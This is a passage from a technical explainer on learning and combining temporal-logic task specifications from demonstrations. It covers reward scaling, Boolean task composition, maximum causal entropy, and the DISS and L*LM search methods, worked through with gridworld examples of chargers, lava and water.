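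| Short cut | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Staying put | 0% | 100% | 0% |

If an engineer adds the rewards for charging and avoiding lava, weighting charging w times as heavily, the robot stays put when w is below 0.67, takes the careful route when w is between 0.67 and 1.5, and walks through the lava when w is above 1.5. If the engineer instead gives it the single specification "charge and avoid lava", the robot takes the careful route, and the engineer doesn't have to choose w.

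The drawback is that a partly completed task earns no credit. A robot that stays safely where it is scores 0, the same as one that burns. If the careful route worked only 1 per cent of the time, the robot would still try it, because a small chance of success scores higher than none. An owner who prefers a flat battery to a burnt robot has to include that preference in the specification.

### Soft versions of "or" and "and"

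Rewards also have proven composition rules, which apply to softly optimal agents. These agents trade reward against randomness, much like the demonstrator in the noisy-choice model.

Todorov, in *Compositionality of optimal control laws* (2009), gives an exact rule for a soft "or". He considers several control problems that have the same dynamics and the same costs along the way and differ only in the final cost fₖ of ending in each state. The controller also pays for steering, and the more it changes what the system would have done by itself, the more it pays. If the final cost of a new problem is

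f = −ln(w₁·exp(−f₁) + w₂·exp(−f₂))

then the best controller for it is a mixture of the two existing controllers, in proportions that depend on the current state. With equal weights, f is close to the smaller of the two costs up to a constant, so the system can do well by reaching either target. In a simulation of a human arm, a mixture of this kind chose between two targets as it moved and could switch if something pushed the hand.

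The combined controller still requires values for the weights w₁ and w₂. Doubling a weight has the same effect as lowering that problem's final cost by ln 2, or about 0.69. The scale of the final costs also matters, because the controller trades them off against the cost of steering. The combined controller's behaviour therefore depends on both the zero point and the unit of each cost.

For robots, "and" is usually the more useful combination. In *Composable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Haarnoja, Pong and colleagues (2018) use a simple approximation to it. They train a softly optimal policy for each of two rewards, average the policies' Q-functions, and let the robot act on the average. A Q-function gives the value of taking an action in a state and behaving well afterwards. The resulting policy is generally not optimal for the averaged reward, but the researchers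 prove a limit on how far it falls short. The limit grows with the disagreement between the two original policies, added up over the states the robot may visit. It is infinite for two different deterministic policies, and the researchers expect it to be loose in general.

In a simulated pushing task, the combined policies left a cylinder 0.09 to 0.15 units from its target, compared with 0.11 to 0.18 for policies trained directly on the combined task. On a real robot arm, one policy was trained to stack Lego blocks and another to avoid an obstacle. With the obstacle in place, the stacking policy hit it in all ten trials, though it still stacked the blocks in three of them. The avoidance policy never stacked the blocks. The combined policy avoided the obstacle and stacked the blocks in all ten trials.

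Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues object that a robot can stay within a limit on lost reward and still break a safety rule. They are right, and a tighter limit would not help. With rewards of 10 for a charger and −5 for lava, as in the earlier example, even a robot that was optimal for the averaged reward would cross the lava. The Lego trials do not rule out collisions either, because a robot that hit the obstacle a quarter of the time would still get through ten trials without a collision about 6 per cent of the time.

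### Combining plans is harder than combining tasks

Ideally, a robot that has learned to perform A and B separately could perform "A and B" without further training. *A Boolean Task Algebra for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) proves that this is possible for "and", "or" and "not", assuming that the tasks consist of reaching one of several goals, that they take place in the same deterministic environment, and that each move on the way to a goal has the same reward in every task.

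*A Goal-Set Characterization of Task Composition in the Boolean Task Algebra* (Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof, 2026) studies the case in which every goal has either a high or a low final reward, and these two values are the same for all tasks. It shows that a task is then fully defined by its set of high-reward goals. The robot needs to learn only two tables of values, one for a task in which all goals have the high reward and one for a task in which all have the low reward. For any new task, it looks up the wanted goals in the first table and the others in the second. The original method required eight training tasks for 64 goals, but the additional tasks did not improve performance in the paper's experiments.

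The algebra works without an exchange rate because the tasks have the same two final rewards from the start, but it covers a narrow class of problems. *Safety-Aware Task Composition for Discrete and Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that it is designed for reaching goals by the shortest path, so it must be extended to handle rules about what happens on the way, such as keeping out of lava.

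A deeper problem arises when actions have random outcomes, because the best plan for reaching either of two goals may differ from the best plan for each. Suppose one button opens room X 60 per cent of the time, another opens room Y 60 per cent of the time, and both otherwise do nothing. A third button always opens one of the two rooms, with equal probability. The third button is best for reaching "X or Y", but a robot that had learned only the best plan for each room would never press it. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof give a counterexample in which, at worst, every set of goals needs its own plan, which means about a million plans for 20 goals.

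The sets combine in the same way whether or not the environment is random. A person can join two specifications in one line, but the robot may then have to plan for the combination from scratch.

### Sets that no state-based reward can express

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) prove in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that some tasks that can be written as specifications cannot be written as Markov rewards, which depend only on the current state, the action and the next state. One of their examples is a task that requires an agent to choose each of two actions in exactly one of two states.

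A robot that has to water a plant exactly once a day faces this task. It passes the plant in the morning and in the evening, and the state records only the time of day. Let m₁ and m₀ be the rewards for watering and not watering in the morning, and e₁ and e₀ the same for the evening, with any discount already included. The totals are:

- morning only: m₁ + e₀
- evening only: m₀ + e₁
- both: m₁ + e₁
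- neither: m₀ + e₀

The two acceptable totals add up to m₁ + m₀ + e₁ + e₀, and so do the two unacceptable ones, so the acceptable days cannot both score higher than both unacceptable days. If both acceptable days are optimal, drowning the plant and letting it dry out are optimal too. The task can be specified instead as the set containing the two acceptable days.

Abel and colleagues define their acceptable sets over policies, whereas a specification is a set of traces. The difference doesn't matter in the plant example, because each policy produces one trace. Abel and colleagues treat orderings of traces separately and find that some of these also have no Markov reward. They also prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that suits them all. This supports the complaint that rewards are brittle, since an engineer may need to know the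 environment before choosing the reward.

To see how common the problem is, Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every configuration they tested, some of the 200 sets had no suitable reward. The share with a suitable reward fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Random sets are a poor guide to the tasks people actually give, so this experiment does not show how often the limitation matters in practice.

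As with the drying rule, the limitation disappears once the state includes the right memory, which here is whether the robot has already watered the plant. Vazquez-Chanlatte starts from a specification and uses the same device to turn it into a Markov reward, adding to the environment's state the state of a finite automaton, a simple machine that reads a trace step by step and tracks what matters for the rule. The limitation therefore matters mainly when a learner still has to infer what the memory should contain.

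There are also objectives that specifications cannot express. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) observes that, for deterministic policies in a deterministic environment, a temporal-logic formula can only divide policies into two groups, so it cannot rank three of them, as "run as fast as possible" does. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues concede that their specifications cannot express this objective, but they suggest recasting it as "win the race". If the runner has some chance of losing at every step, the best way to win is to run fast. This works only in a random environment, where the chance of losing at each step determines how much speed matters.

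### The probability of a demonstration

To infer a specification, a learner needs to know how probable the demonstrations would be if the demonstrator were trying to satisfy it. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues assume that the demonstrator satisfies φ with probability p, called the competency, and otherwise acts as randomly as possible. By the principle of maximum entropy, the probability of a trace ξ is

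Pr(ξ | φ) = w(ξ)·exp(λ·φ(ξ)) / Z

Here φ(ξ) is the reward of trace ξ, either 1 or 0, and w(ξ) is the probability that the environment responds to the trace's actions as recorded. In a deterministic environment, w is 1 for every possible trace. Z again makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Let W be the sum of w over all acceptable traces and V the sum over all unacceptable ones. The acceptable traces must have a total probability of p, and the others a total of 1 − p:

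p = exp(λ)·W / Z

1 − p = V / Z

The first equation gives exp(λ)/Z = p/W, so an acceptable trace has probability w(ξ)·p/W. The second gives 1/Z = (1 − p)/V, so an unacceptable trace has probability w(ξ)·(1 − p)/V.

Now compare this demonstrator with one who picks every action at random. The random actor produces the trace ξ with probability w(ξ)/(W + V). It satisfies the specification with probability q = W/(W + V), the random satisfaction rate. Substituting q for W and V gives

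- for an acceptable trace: Pr(ξ | φ) = Pr(ξ | random actions)·p/q
- for any other trace: Pr(ξ | φ) = Pr(ξ | random actions)·(1 − p)/(1 − q)

Suppose there are 1,000 traces, each with a probability of 0.001 under random actions, and 100 of them are acceptable, so q = 0.1. If p = 0.9, each acceptable trace has a probability of 0.9/100 = 0.009, nine times its probability under random actions. Each unacceptable trace has a probability of 0.1/900, or about 0.00011, one ninth of its probability under random actions.

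Dividing the equation for p by the one for 1 − p gives p/(1 − p) = exp(λ)·q/(1 − q), and taking logarithms gives

λ = ln(p/(1 − p)) − ln(q/(1 − q)) = logit(p) − logit(q)

In the example, λ is 2.20 + 2.20 ≈ 4.39, and exp(λ) is 81, the ratio of 9 to 1/9. In this model p and q determine λ, whereas in reward learning the learner could not separate it from the size of the reward. A learner can estimate p from the share of demonstrations that satisfy the specification and calculate q from the model of the environment.

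The derivation uses plain maximum entropy rather than maximum causal entropy. Vazquez-Chanlatte explains that this is harmless if the environment is deterministic, or if events along the way rarely change what the demonstrator does next.

### Ten demonstrations and two candidates

Suppose a learner has ten demonstrations and two candidate specifications. Nine of the ten demonstrations satisfy the first candidate, and nine satisfy the second, so the learner sets p = 0.9 for both. The candidates differ only in how easily random actions satisfy them:

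| | Rare candidate | Common candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Random satisfaction rate q | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Factor for a satisfying demonstration, p/q | 9 | 1.8 |
| Factor for a failing demonstration, (1 − p)/(1 − q) | 0.11 | 0.2 |
| λ | 4.39 | 2.20 |
| Average gain per demonstration | 1.76 nats | 0.37 nats |

The gain is the logarithm of the factor, averaged over the demonstrations:

p·ln(p/q) + (1 − p)·ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

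For the rare candidate this is 0.9 × 2.20 − 0.1 × 2.20 = 1.76 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms). This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the demonstrator's success rate is from the random one.

Over ten demonstrations, the rare candidate leads by 10 × (1.76 − 0.37) = 13.9 nats. Equivalently, each of the nine successes multiplies the odds for the rare candidate by 9/1.8 = 5, and the one failure multiplies them by 0.11/0.2 = 0.56, which gives 5⁹ × 0.56, or about 1.1 million. If the learner considered the two candidates equally probable beforehand, it should now favour the rare one by about a million to one, even though the demonstrator satisfied both equally often.

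Someone who moved at random would have about a 1 per cent chance of satisfying the common candidate in at least nine of ten attempts, and about a one in 110 million chance of doing the same for the rare candidate. A demonstrator who succeeds nine times at something so hard to do by accident was very probably trying to do it. Vazquez-Chanlatte interprets the score as a measure of how untypical the demonstrations would be of random behaviour.

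The score needs a correction because it cannot distinguish a demonstrator who pursues a goal from one who pursues its opposite and nearly always fails. For example, "not the rare candidate" has p = 0.1 and q = 0.9, so it also scores 1.76 nats. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues therefore rule out any candidate for which p is below q, assuming that a demonstrator does at least as well as chance.

The preference for rare specifications generalises the size principle, an idea from research on how people learn concepts. Tenenbaum studied it using the task of inferring a rectangle from a few points inside it. Suppose three points lie in a square of 4 square centimetres, which lies inside a square of 400 square centimetres. Three points drawn at random from the large square would be very unlikely to all land in the small one. Each point has a probability density of 1/4 under the small square and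 1/400 under the large one, so the three points together favour the small square by 100³, or a million to one.

In a deterministic environment, q is the number of acceptable traces divided by the number of all possible traces. If the demonstrator never fails, each demonstration has a probability of 1 divided by the number of acceptable traces, which is the size principle. The formula with p and q extends this principle to demonstrators who sometimes fail. Like the size principle, the formula favours the smallest set that fits the demonstrations, which contains only the recorded traces, so a learner also needs some prior preference for simple rules.

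### Why the values 0 and 1 do not matter

Since the size of a reward causes so much trouble elsewhere, it is natural to suspect the choice of 1 for success and 0 for failure. Suppose an acceptable trace earns a and any other trace earns b. An acceptable trace is then exp(λ′·(a − b)) times as probable, relative to random actions, as an unacceptable one, where λ′ is the new rationality coefficient. To make the demonstrator succeed with the same probability p as before, the learner has to set

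λ′ = λ / (a − b)

With that value, every trace has exactly the same probability as under 1 and 0. For the rare candidate:

| Value of success, a | Value of failure, b | λ′ that gives p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4.39 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.044 |
| 7 | 5 | 2.20 |
| 5 | 5 | none |

The last row shows the only exception. The argument requires a and b to differ. Vazquez-Chanlatte writes that it holds unless both are zero, but if both are 5, the expected reward is 5 whatever the demonstrator does, and no λ′ can make success more likely than it is under random actions. If λ′ has to be positive, a must be larger than b.

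Any reward whose λ is unknown can be rescaled in the same way, but only a reward with two values is completely fixed by the rescaling. Suppose an engineer distinguishes three outcomes: a charged robot, a flat one and a burnt one. Setting the best to 1 and the worst to 0 still leaves the value of the flat robot open. If that value is 0.9, the robot should rarely take risks to reach a charger, and if it is 0.1, the robot should take many. A success rate does not determine this number, but it does not need to, because a specification does not contain it.

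The values do have to match when tasks are combined. Suppose that task A has the values 100 and 0, task B has the values 7 and 5, and the combined reward is the smaller of the two. The robot then earns 7 for doing both tasks, 5 for doing only A, and 0 otherwise. This is no longer "A and B", because doing A alone earns unintended partial credit. Relabelling both tasks with 1 and 0 before combining them removes the problem. Unlike giving ordinary rewards equal range or equal spread, this normalisation doesn't change the prediction for either task, and the combined task depends only on the two sets. The learner still has to supply p and q, and the comparison between candidates depends heavily on both.

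### The gridworld experiment

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues published the method at NeurIPS 2018 with one experiment, on the grid of chargers, lava and water. Engineers have already programmed the robot to reach a charger and never touch lava, but they haven't programmed it to avoid charging while wet. A person gives five demonstrations to convey this extra rule.

The learner chooses among 930 candidates. Each combines the known rule with a short formula about the four colours, built from "historically", "once", "since", "and", "not" and "if". Some are plausible and others are not, such as one that requires the robot to be wet before it enters lava.

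Checking whether five demonstrations satisfy a formula is quick. Calculating q takes longer, because the program has to count how many of all possible courses of events satisfy the formula. In theory, no method can be expected to be fast in every case. Here the program stored the possibilities in a compact diagram, and each calculation took 0.4 seconds on average.

The learner saves time by starting with the strictest candidates and working towards the more permissive ones. If one candidate's set lies inside another's and the same demonstrations satisfy both, the smaller set has the lower q and therefore the higher score, so the learner can skip calculating q for the larger one. The learner needs to calculate q for a candidate only if it accepts more of the demonstrations than each of the stricter candidates directly below it.

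The search took about 95 seconds and calculated q for 172 candidates, or 18 per cent of them. It returned exactly the drying rule. Joined to the rule that the robot already had, the full task reads:

- historically not red, and
- once yellow, and
- historically, if yellow and once blue, then not blue since brown

The last line came from the demonstrations, and adding it required no change to the other two. Removing the top-left charger had made the robot with the learned reward go wrong, but the combined rule still rejects every route through lava after that change.

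This experiment demonstrates the idea clearly but gives very little evidence about how well it works. It used one grid, one missing rule and one set of five demonstrations, and the correct answer was among the candidates. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues argue from the formula that a robot pursuing the combined specification must perform both tasks, and they confirm that suitable routes exist, but they report no trials of a robot doing so. The experiment also tests only half of the claim about composition, because the robot learned one rule from demonstrations and was given the other by its engineers. It did not test combining two rules that had been inferred separately.

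The conference's reviewers made similar points about the version that Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues submitted. One found strong theory but "weak experimental support", and asked how agents behaved when they pursued the learned specifications. Another called the problem "toy-sized" and noted that the result depends heavily on a hand-built pool of candidates. The submitted version used two pools of 127 candidates, and its search was three times as fast as checking every candidate, compared with about 5.5 times as fast in the final version, where the pool was about seven times larger. Two of the three reviewers raised their scores after reading the replies, although one of them still wanted a test on another environment. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia later extended the probability model to random environments, and *Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (2021) addressed searching much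 larger classes of candidates.

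## Comparing specifications in random environments and large candidate classes

The formula that scores a specification from p and q is exact when each action has a predictable result, but it becomes unreliable when, for example, a robot can slip. The search that used the formula could list all 930 candidates, but a learner that considers every possible automaton can't list its candidates because there are infinitely many.

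### Why plain maximum entropy assumes good luck

Suppose a robot has to open a door by pressing one of two buttons. One always opens the door, and the other opens it half the time. If the door opens in 94 per cent of the demonstrations, the demonstrator must be pressing the reliable button 88 per cent of the time, since 0.88 + 0.12 × 0.5 = 0.94.

Plain maximum entropy gives a different answer because it multiplies the probability of every successful trace by exp(λ), including those in which the unreliable button happens to work.

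| | Plain maximum entropy | Maximum causal entropy |
|---|---|---|
| λ that gives 94 per cent success | 1.65 | 3.98 |
| Presses the reliable button | 63% | 88% |
| Unreliable button works when pressed | 84% | 50% |

The plain model reaches the right success rate by changing the odds of the unreliable button, which no demonstrator can do. Increasing λ does not fix this, because the weight of the failed traces goes to zero but the lucky traces keep half the weight of the reliable ones. The model therefore predicts the reliable button at most two thirds of the time, however careful the demonstrator is.

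Maximum causal entropy picks the most random of the policies that succeed with probability p, without changing the environment's probabilities. Vazquez-Chanlatte compares the two kinds of entropy to two ways of describing a race. Someone who knows the later positions needs to say less about the earlier ones, but a live commentator does not know what comes later, and neither does a robot about to move.

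The difference can reverse a ranking. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia consider a single failed demonstration, in which a robot tries to reach a charger without touching lava and the wind blows it off course. With p set to 0.9, the causal model makes the intended task more than three times as likely as avoiding lava alone, charging alone, or a specification that accepts everything. The plain model puts the intended task last because the formula's factor for a failed demonstration, (1 − p)/(1 − q), is smallest for the task that is hardest to satisfy by accident. The causal model also accounts for how the robot moved before and after the wind pushed it.

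### Working backwards from the end of a trace

To find the causal model's predictions, the learner gives every partial trace a value, starting from the complete traces and working backwards:

- complete trace: V(ξ) = λ·φ(ξ)
- action a after a partial trace ξ: Q(ξ, a) = E[V(ξ, a, s′)]
- partial trace: V(ξ) = ln Σₐ exp(Q(ξ, a))

The demonstrator then takes action a with probability exp(Q(ξ, a) − V(ξ)). The calculation averages over chance outcomes, weighted by their true probabilities. For choices, V(ξ) is the logarithm of the sum of exp(Q(ξ, a)) over the available actions, which is close to the best Q when one action is much better than the others.

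With λ = 3.98, Q is 3.98 for the reliable button and 1.99 for the other. The value of standing at this panel is ln(53.5 + 7.3) = 4.11, and the robot presses the reliable button with probability exp(3.98 − 4.11), or 88 per cent. Suppose that one step earlier the robot could have gone to a panel with two dead buttons instead. That panel has a value of ln(1 + 1) = 0.69, so in the model the robot goes to the working panel 97 per cent of the time.

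The dead panel has a positive value because the sum counts every available action, even useless ones. If it had 60 dead buttons, its value would be ln 60 = 4.09, and under this model the robot would go there about half the time. Anyone using this model for learning therefore has to choose carefully what to list as a separate action.

The remaining unknown is λ. The predicted success rate rises with λ, so the learner can double λ until the rate exceeds p and then repeatedly halve the interval that contains the right value. Twenty halvings shrink the interval by a factor of about a million. The learner can estimate p from the demonstrations' success rate or, with only a few demonstrations, set it by hand. If every demonstration succeeds, the estimate is 1, which no finite λ can match as long as failure is possible. In a windy grid, even the best possible policy may sometimes fail.

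### Compressing the tree of possible histories

The recursion needs a value for every history. With four moves, two possible results for each and ten steps, there are 8¹⁰, or about a billion, complete histories, but most do not need separate treatment. Once the robot has touched lava, nothing it does can make the trace acceptable, so all continuations from that point can be replaced by a single "fail". Two histories that leave the robot on the same tile at the same time, equally wet and with the same record so far, can share all their continuations.

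Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia make both simplifications with a binary decision diagram, a compact graph that represents a yes-or-no function of a string of bits. Two bits encode the four moves. Fair coin flips encode chance, so a slip with probability 1/32 corresponds to five flips that all come up heads. The recursion works directly on the compressed graph, with a correction for decisions the graph skips because they make no difference. For each one, the learner adds ln 4 to the value, since the full sum would have counted four equally good moves.

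They prove that the diagram has at most

τ·(log₂|A| + c)·2ᶜ·|A|·|S|·|S_φ|

nodes. Here τ is the number of steps, c the number of coin flips per step, and |A| and |S| the numbers of actions and states. |S_φ| is the number of states of an automaton that can monitor the specification. The size grows only in proportion to τ, and the running time of the whole method is polynomial in τ. In an eight-by-eight grid with ten steps and five coin flips per step, the bound allows about 570,000 nodes for each state of the monitor. The actual diagram for the full gridworld task had 577 nodes and took 1.6 seconds to build.

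The guarantee depends on the specification having a small monitor. A rule that treats every history differently needs an exponentially large one. Finely graded probabilities also increase the bound, because each extra coin flip doubles its last part.

With this method, Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia scored eight candidates for their six gridworld demonstrations. The scores are log likelihoods relative to accepting everything:

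| Candidate | Nodes | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 1 | 0 |
| Avoid lava | 1,797 | −22 |
| Charge | 1,628 | 5 |
| Don't charge while wet | 850 | −10 |
| Avoid lava and charge | 523 | 4 |
| Avoid lava and don't charge while wet | 1,913 | −2 |
| Charge and don't charge while wet | 1,842 | 15 |
| All three rules | 577 | 27 |

The three rules' individual scores add up to −27, but the combined rules score +27. Adding the lava rule to "charge" lowers the score by 1, but adding it to "charge and don't charge while wet" raises it by 12. A learner therefore cannot test rules one at a time and keep those that score well. The lava rule may score low on its own because the demonstrators took risks near lava that make sense only for someone trying to reach a charger.

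### When the smallest set always wins

With the same p, the formula always ranks the smaller of two nested specifications higher if both fit the same demonstrations. Vazquez-Chanlatte warns that a learner that relies on likelihood alone will overfit.

In the earlier example, 100 of the 1,000 traces satisfied the rare candidate, and so did nine of the ten demonstrations. A candidate that accepts only those nine recorded traces, assuming they are all different, has a q of 0.009 instead of 0.1. It makes each successful demonstration 11 times as probable as the rare candidate does. Over the ten demonstrations it leads by 21.6 nats, or more than two billion to one, even though it rejects the other 91 ways of doing the task.

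Random outcomes weaken the causal model's tendency to favor smaller specifications, but do not eliminate it. Removing traces from a specification makes the recorded moves look more like the only good ones, but it can also make them look riskier, because fewer of their possible results count as success. For example, a demonstrator's walk along the edge of the lava is easier to explain if the specification accepts some way of continuing after a slip.

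### Adding the length of the rule

The usual remedy is to make complicated rules less probable from the start. The learner gives a rule that takes L(φ) nats to write down a prior probability proportional to exp(−L(φ)). The most probable specification is then the one with the lowest

U(φ) = L(φ) − ln Pr(demonstrations | φ)

The second term is also a length. An efficient code gives likely events short descriptions and unlikely events long ones. An event with a probability of 1 in 100 takes ln 100 = 4.6 nats, or 6.6 bits. U is therefore the total length of a message that first states the rule and then describes the demonstrations to someone who knows the rule. Maximum causal entropy suits this purpose because, of all predictions consistent with the observed success rate, it minimizes the worst-case expected length of the second part.

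In the example, naming one of 1,000 traces takes ln 1,000 = 6.9 nats, so a list of nine takes 62. If the general rule takes 20 nats to state, the list takes 42 more but saves only 21.6, so the general rule is preferred. If 100 demonstrations used the same nine routes in the same proportions, the list would save 216 nats and be preferred instead. That would be reasonable, because someone who uses only nine of a hundred available routes probably has a reason.

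A rule's length and how surprising the behaviour is under that rule can both be measured in nats, so a learner can decide whether a longer rule reduces the surprise enough to justify its extra length. Neither the length nor the likelihood shows how much the rule matters. For example, "never touch red" and "never touch brown" are equally long, but red tiles destroy the robot and brown ones dry it.

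The lengths also depend on the language in which the learner writes its rules. If the language has a word for "wet", the drying rule is "never charge while wet". Without that word, the rule has to describe the order in which the robot visited blue, brown and yellow tiles. Similarly, "charge by step 50" is short in a language with numerals, but an automaton needs a separate state for each step it counts. These differences can decide the result when there are only one or two demonstrations, but would rarely affect it when there are hundreds.

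Researchers can also weight the two lengths differently. In his thesis, Vazquez-Chanlatte multiplies the rule's length by a weight, which he sets to 1/50 in his experiments. He describes this as expecting a task that takes no more than about 50 nats to state. The true rule takes about 40, which adds only 0.8 to the score at that weight. In the example with 1,000 traces, the memorised list would add an extra 0.84 and easily get the better score.

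### Searching by asking why the demonstrator did not take another route

Even with a good way to score specifications, the learner needs candidates to score. *Demonstration Informed Specification Search*, or DISS, looks for them among deterministic finite automata, which read a sequence of tile colours and end in an accepting or a rejecting state. There are infinitely many such automata, and no gradient to guide small changes that would improve one.

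DISS replaces this problem with an easier one, finding a small automaton that agrees with a list of sequences labelled acceptable or unacceptable. Existing programs do this well in practice. The demonstrations come without labels, so DISS invents labelled examples, one at a time:

1. Guess a small automaton that agrees with the labels so far. At the start there are none.
2. Work out how a demonstrator with this task would behave, and find a point where the recorded behaviour is surprising.
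3. Find a likely route that leaves the demonstration at that point, and reverse the label that the guess gives it.
4. Learn a new automaton from the enlarged list.

In the motivating example, the robot slips into water, makes a detour to a brown tile and then continues towards a charger. If the current guess is "charge and avoid lava", the detour is surprising because the robot could have gone straight from the water to the charger. DISS labels that direct route unacceptable, so the next automaton has to reject it. The simplest automaton that does so may be wrong, but further rounds can correct it.

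To choose the point in step 2, DISS calculates how the surprise would change if the routes that leave the demonstration there became more or less valuable. For each recorded action, it calculates the probability of leaving at that point both before and after the action, and subtracts the second from the first. If the guess predicts a direct route to the charger with probability 0.8 and the robot turns towards the brown tile, the difference is 0.8 − 0 = 0.8. If these differences add up to a positive number, the routes not taken look too attractive, so DISS relabels an acceptable one as unacceptable. A negative total usually means a recorded action looks too risky, so DISS relabels an unacceptable continuation as acceptable.

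Because nobody has confirmed these labels, the search must be able to discard them. It sometimes accepts a guess with a worse score, and at regular intervals it returns to one of the best guesses so far.

DISS also assumes that different actions lead to different results. If two moves do the same thing, the search may treat one as taken and the other as not taken, and so label the demonstration itself unacceptable. The proposed fix treats all moves as equivalent until some guess gives them different values.

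### Two experiments with one or two demonstrations

Both experiments use an eight-by-eight grid in which the wind pushes the robot down with probability 1/32. In one, the learner sees only the unfinished demonstration with the slip and the detour, and is told that the robot must charge and avoid lava. In the other, it sees two complete demonstrations and is given no rules, so every automaton over the four colours is a candidate. The paper and the thesis report separate versions with different settings.

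| | One unfinished demonstration, two rules known | Two complete demonstrations, no rules known |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds to a good automaton, paper | Fewer than 6 | Large improvement at round 15 |
| Rounds to the best automaton, thesis | 1–2 | 10–30 |
| Running time in the paper: DISS | 353 s | 542 s |
| Running time: DISS with random branching points | 464 s | 764 s |
| Running time: listing automata by size | 820 s | 617 s |

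In the thesis, listing automata by size took 13 rounds in the easier experiment, where the learner also knew two acceptable colour sequences. In the harder experiment, comparing the number of rounds overstates DISS's advantage. Planning for each new automaton took most of the time, so DISS's run was only 12 per cent shorter than the run that listed by size.

In both experiments, DISS learned that a robot that has been in the water must dry off before charging. The automata it found still differ from the intended one on some sequences that rarely arise in this layout within 15 steps. Many of these alternatives have the same score, so more search would not separate them. For the same reason, no learner can discover the lava rule from demonstrations in a grid without lava unless its prior already favours the rule.

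The experiments show that one or two demonstrations can be enough under favourable conditions. They used a single small grid, and the programs ignored white tiles and treated a run of one colour as a single visit. The experiments also fixed λ at 10 instead of fitting it to each candidate, although the paper reports nearly identical results when λ was chosen to bring the success rate close to 80 per cent.

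### Asking a language model about the task

People often describe what they want as well as demonstrating it. *L*LM* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Elmaaroufi and colleagues, 2024) adds a written task description to DISS. In each round, the program finds two small automata that agree with the labels so far and picks a colour sequence that only one of them accepts. It then prompts a language model to judge whether the sequence is acceptable under the description. The model can reason freely but must end with "yes", "no" or "unsure". The program adds a "yes" or "no" as a new label and ignores "unsure".

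The researchers tested this on the same kind of grid with two demonstrations and the model Mixtral-8x7B, allowing up to 32 questions per round. Without questions, the search never found an automaton that scored as well as the true one in the rounds allowed, so demonstrations alone did worse here than the original experiments suggested. Asking more questions generally improved the scores, and many runs found the true automaton.

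Even when the description stated all three rules, the search needed 5 to 15 rounds of analysing the demonstrations. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues conclude that the text alone was not enough. Another possible reason is that the model applied the text carelessly. In the exchange they print, it often checks only one rule before answering. Far stronger models exist in 2026, so the number of rounds is a poor guide to how many a current model would need.

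Letting the model answer "unsure" helped. Without that option, it often made up an answer after expressing uncertainty in its reasoning, which added features to the automaton that neither the description nor the demonstrations supported. When the description left out the drying rule, the demonstrations could largely compensate for the omission.

Each answer is a label that the next automaton must match, even if the answer is wrong, and it does not enter the score in nats. To weigh a description against demonstrations, a learner would need to know the probability that someone with a given task in mind would describe it in those words.

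### Recordings that may be wrong

*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) also uses questions that separate candidates, as its title indicates. *Learning Probabilistic Temporal Logic Specifications for Stochastic Systems* (2025) deals with specifications that involve probabilities. *ConformalNL2LTL* (2025) and *Grammar-Forced Translation of Natural Language to Temporal Logic using LLMs* (2025) translate written language into temporal logic, so demonstrations aren't needed when someone can put the task into words.

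In *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty*, Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes (2026) study recording errors, such as a faulty sensor reporting lava where there was none, rather than randomness in the environment. Their learner receives traces already labelled good or bad and looks for the smallest temporal-logic formula that separates them. It assumes that each recording contains at most k wrong entries and considers every true trace that could have produced it. A good recording fits a formula if at least one of its possible traces satisfies the formula, and a bad recording fits if at least one violates it.

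They report that, when the recordings are unreliable, this method recovers formulas closer to the true ones than existing methods do. However, the number of possible originals grows quickly with k. A ten-step recording with four yes-or-no colour readings per step has 41 possible originals if k is 1, and 10,701 if k is 3.

The method takes the shortest formula that misclassifies no more than a chosen share of the recordings, rather than adding the formula's length to the surprise of the data. This share and k therefore together determine how much evidence a longer formula needs. Even k = 1 can make the test lenient. A good recording with one step on lava is then compatible with "never touch lava", because the lava reading could be the error.

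## Where the scale problem returns in specification inference

A robot can combine "charge" with "avoid lava" without an exchange rate because neither specification has a unit. But a learner needs the numbers λ, p and q to infer a specification. A robot needs more numbers when it cannot satisfy every rule or does not know which of several rules its user intends. Some of these numbers change with the setting, and others are exchange rates.

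### Why λ does not measure how much someone cares

The formula λ = logit(p) − logit(q) combines the demonstrator's success rate with the difficulty of succeeding by accident. Suppose someone succeeds 90 per cent of the time at switching off a smoking toaster and 90 per cent of the time at finding a matching pair of socks. Random button presses would switch off the toaster 10 per cent of the time, and a random search would find a matching pair 0.1 per cent of the time. λ is then 4.4 for the toaster and 9.1 for the socks. A robot that added the two 1-or-0 rewards with λ as their weights would prioritize finding the socks over switching off the toaster.

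λ is also higher when the demonstrator is more reliable. If the demonstrator switched off the toaster 99.9 per cent of the time, λ would be 9.1 for that task too. The value depends on the model of the demonstrator as well. For the door with two buttons, at the same success rate, λ was more than twice as large under maximum causal entropy as under plain maximum entropy.

λ therefore cannot serve as an exchange rate, but Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues do not use it as one. They combine the sets of acceptable traces, and a learner can then calculate a new λ for the combined task. If success at the toaster and success at the socks are independent, the demonstrator does both 81 per cent of the time and random actions do both 0.01 per cent of the time, so λ is 10.7. The two separate values add up to 13.5. A robot that simply maximises its chance of success does not need λ at all.

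### Scores from different environments

The random satisfaction rate q depends on the environment's layout and the number of steps. Suppose each random step has a 5 per cent chance of landing on a charger and a 5 per cent chance of landing on lava. With more steps, a random robot is more likely to find a charger but less likely to stay out of the lava. The table shows the score, ln(p/q), that a candidate gets from one demonstration that satisfies it when p is 0.95.

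| | 10 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| q for "charge" | 40% | 92% |
| q for "avoid lava" | 60% | 8% |
| Score for "charge" | 0.86 nats | 0.03 nats |
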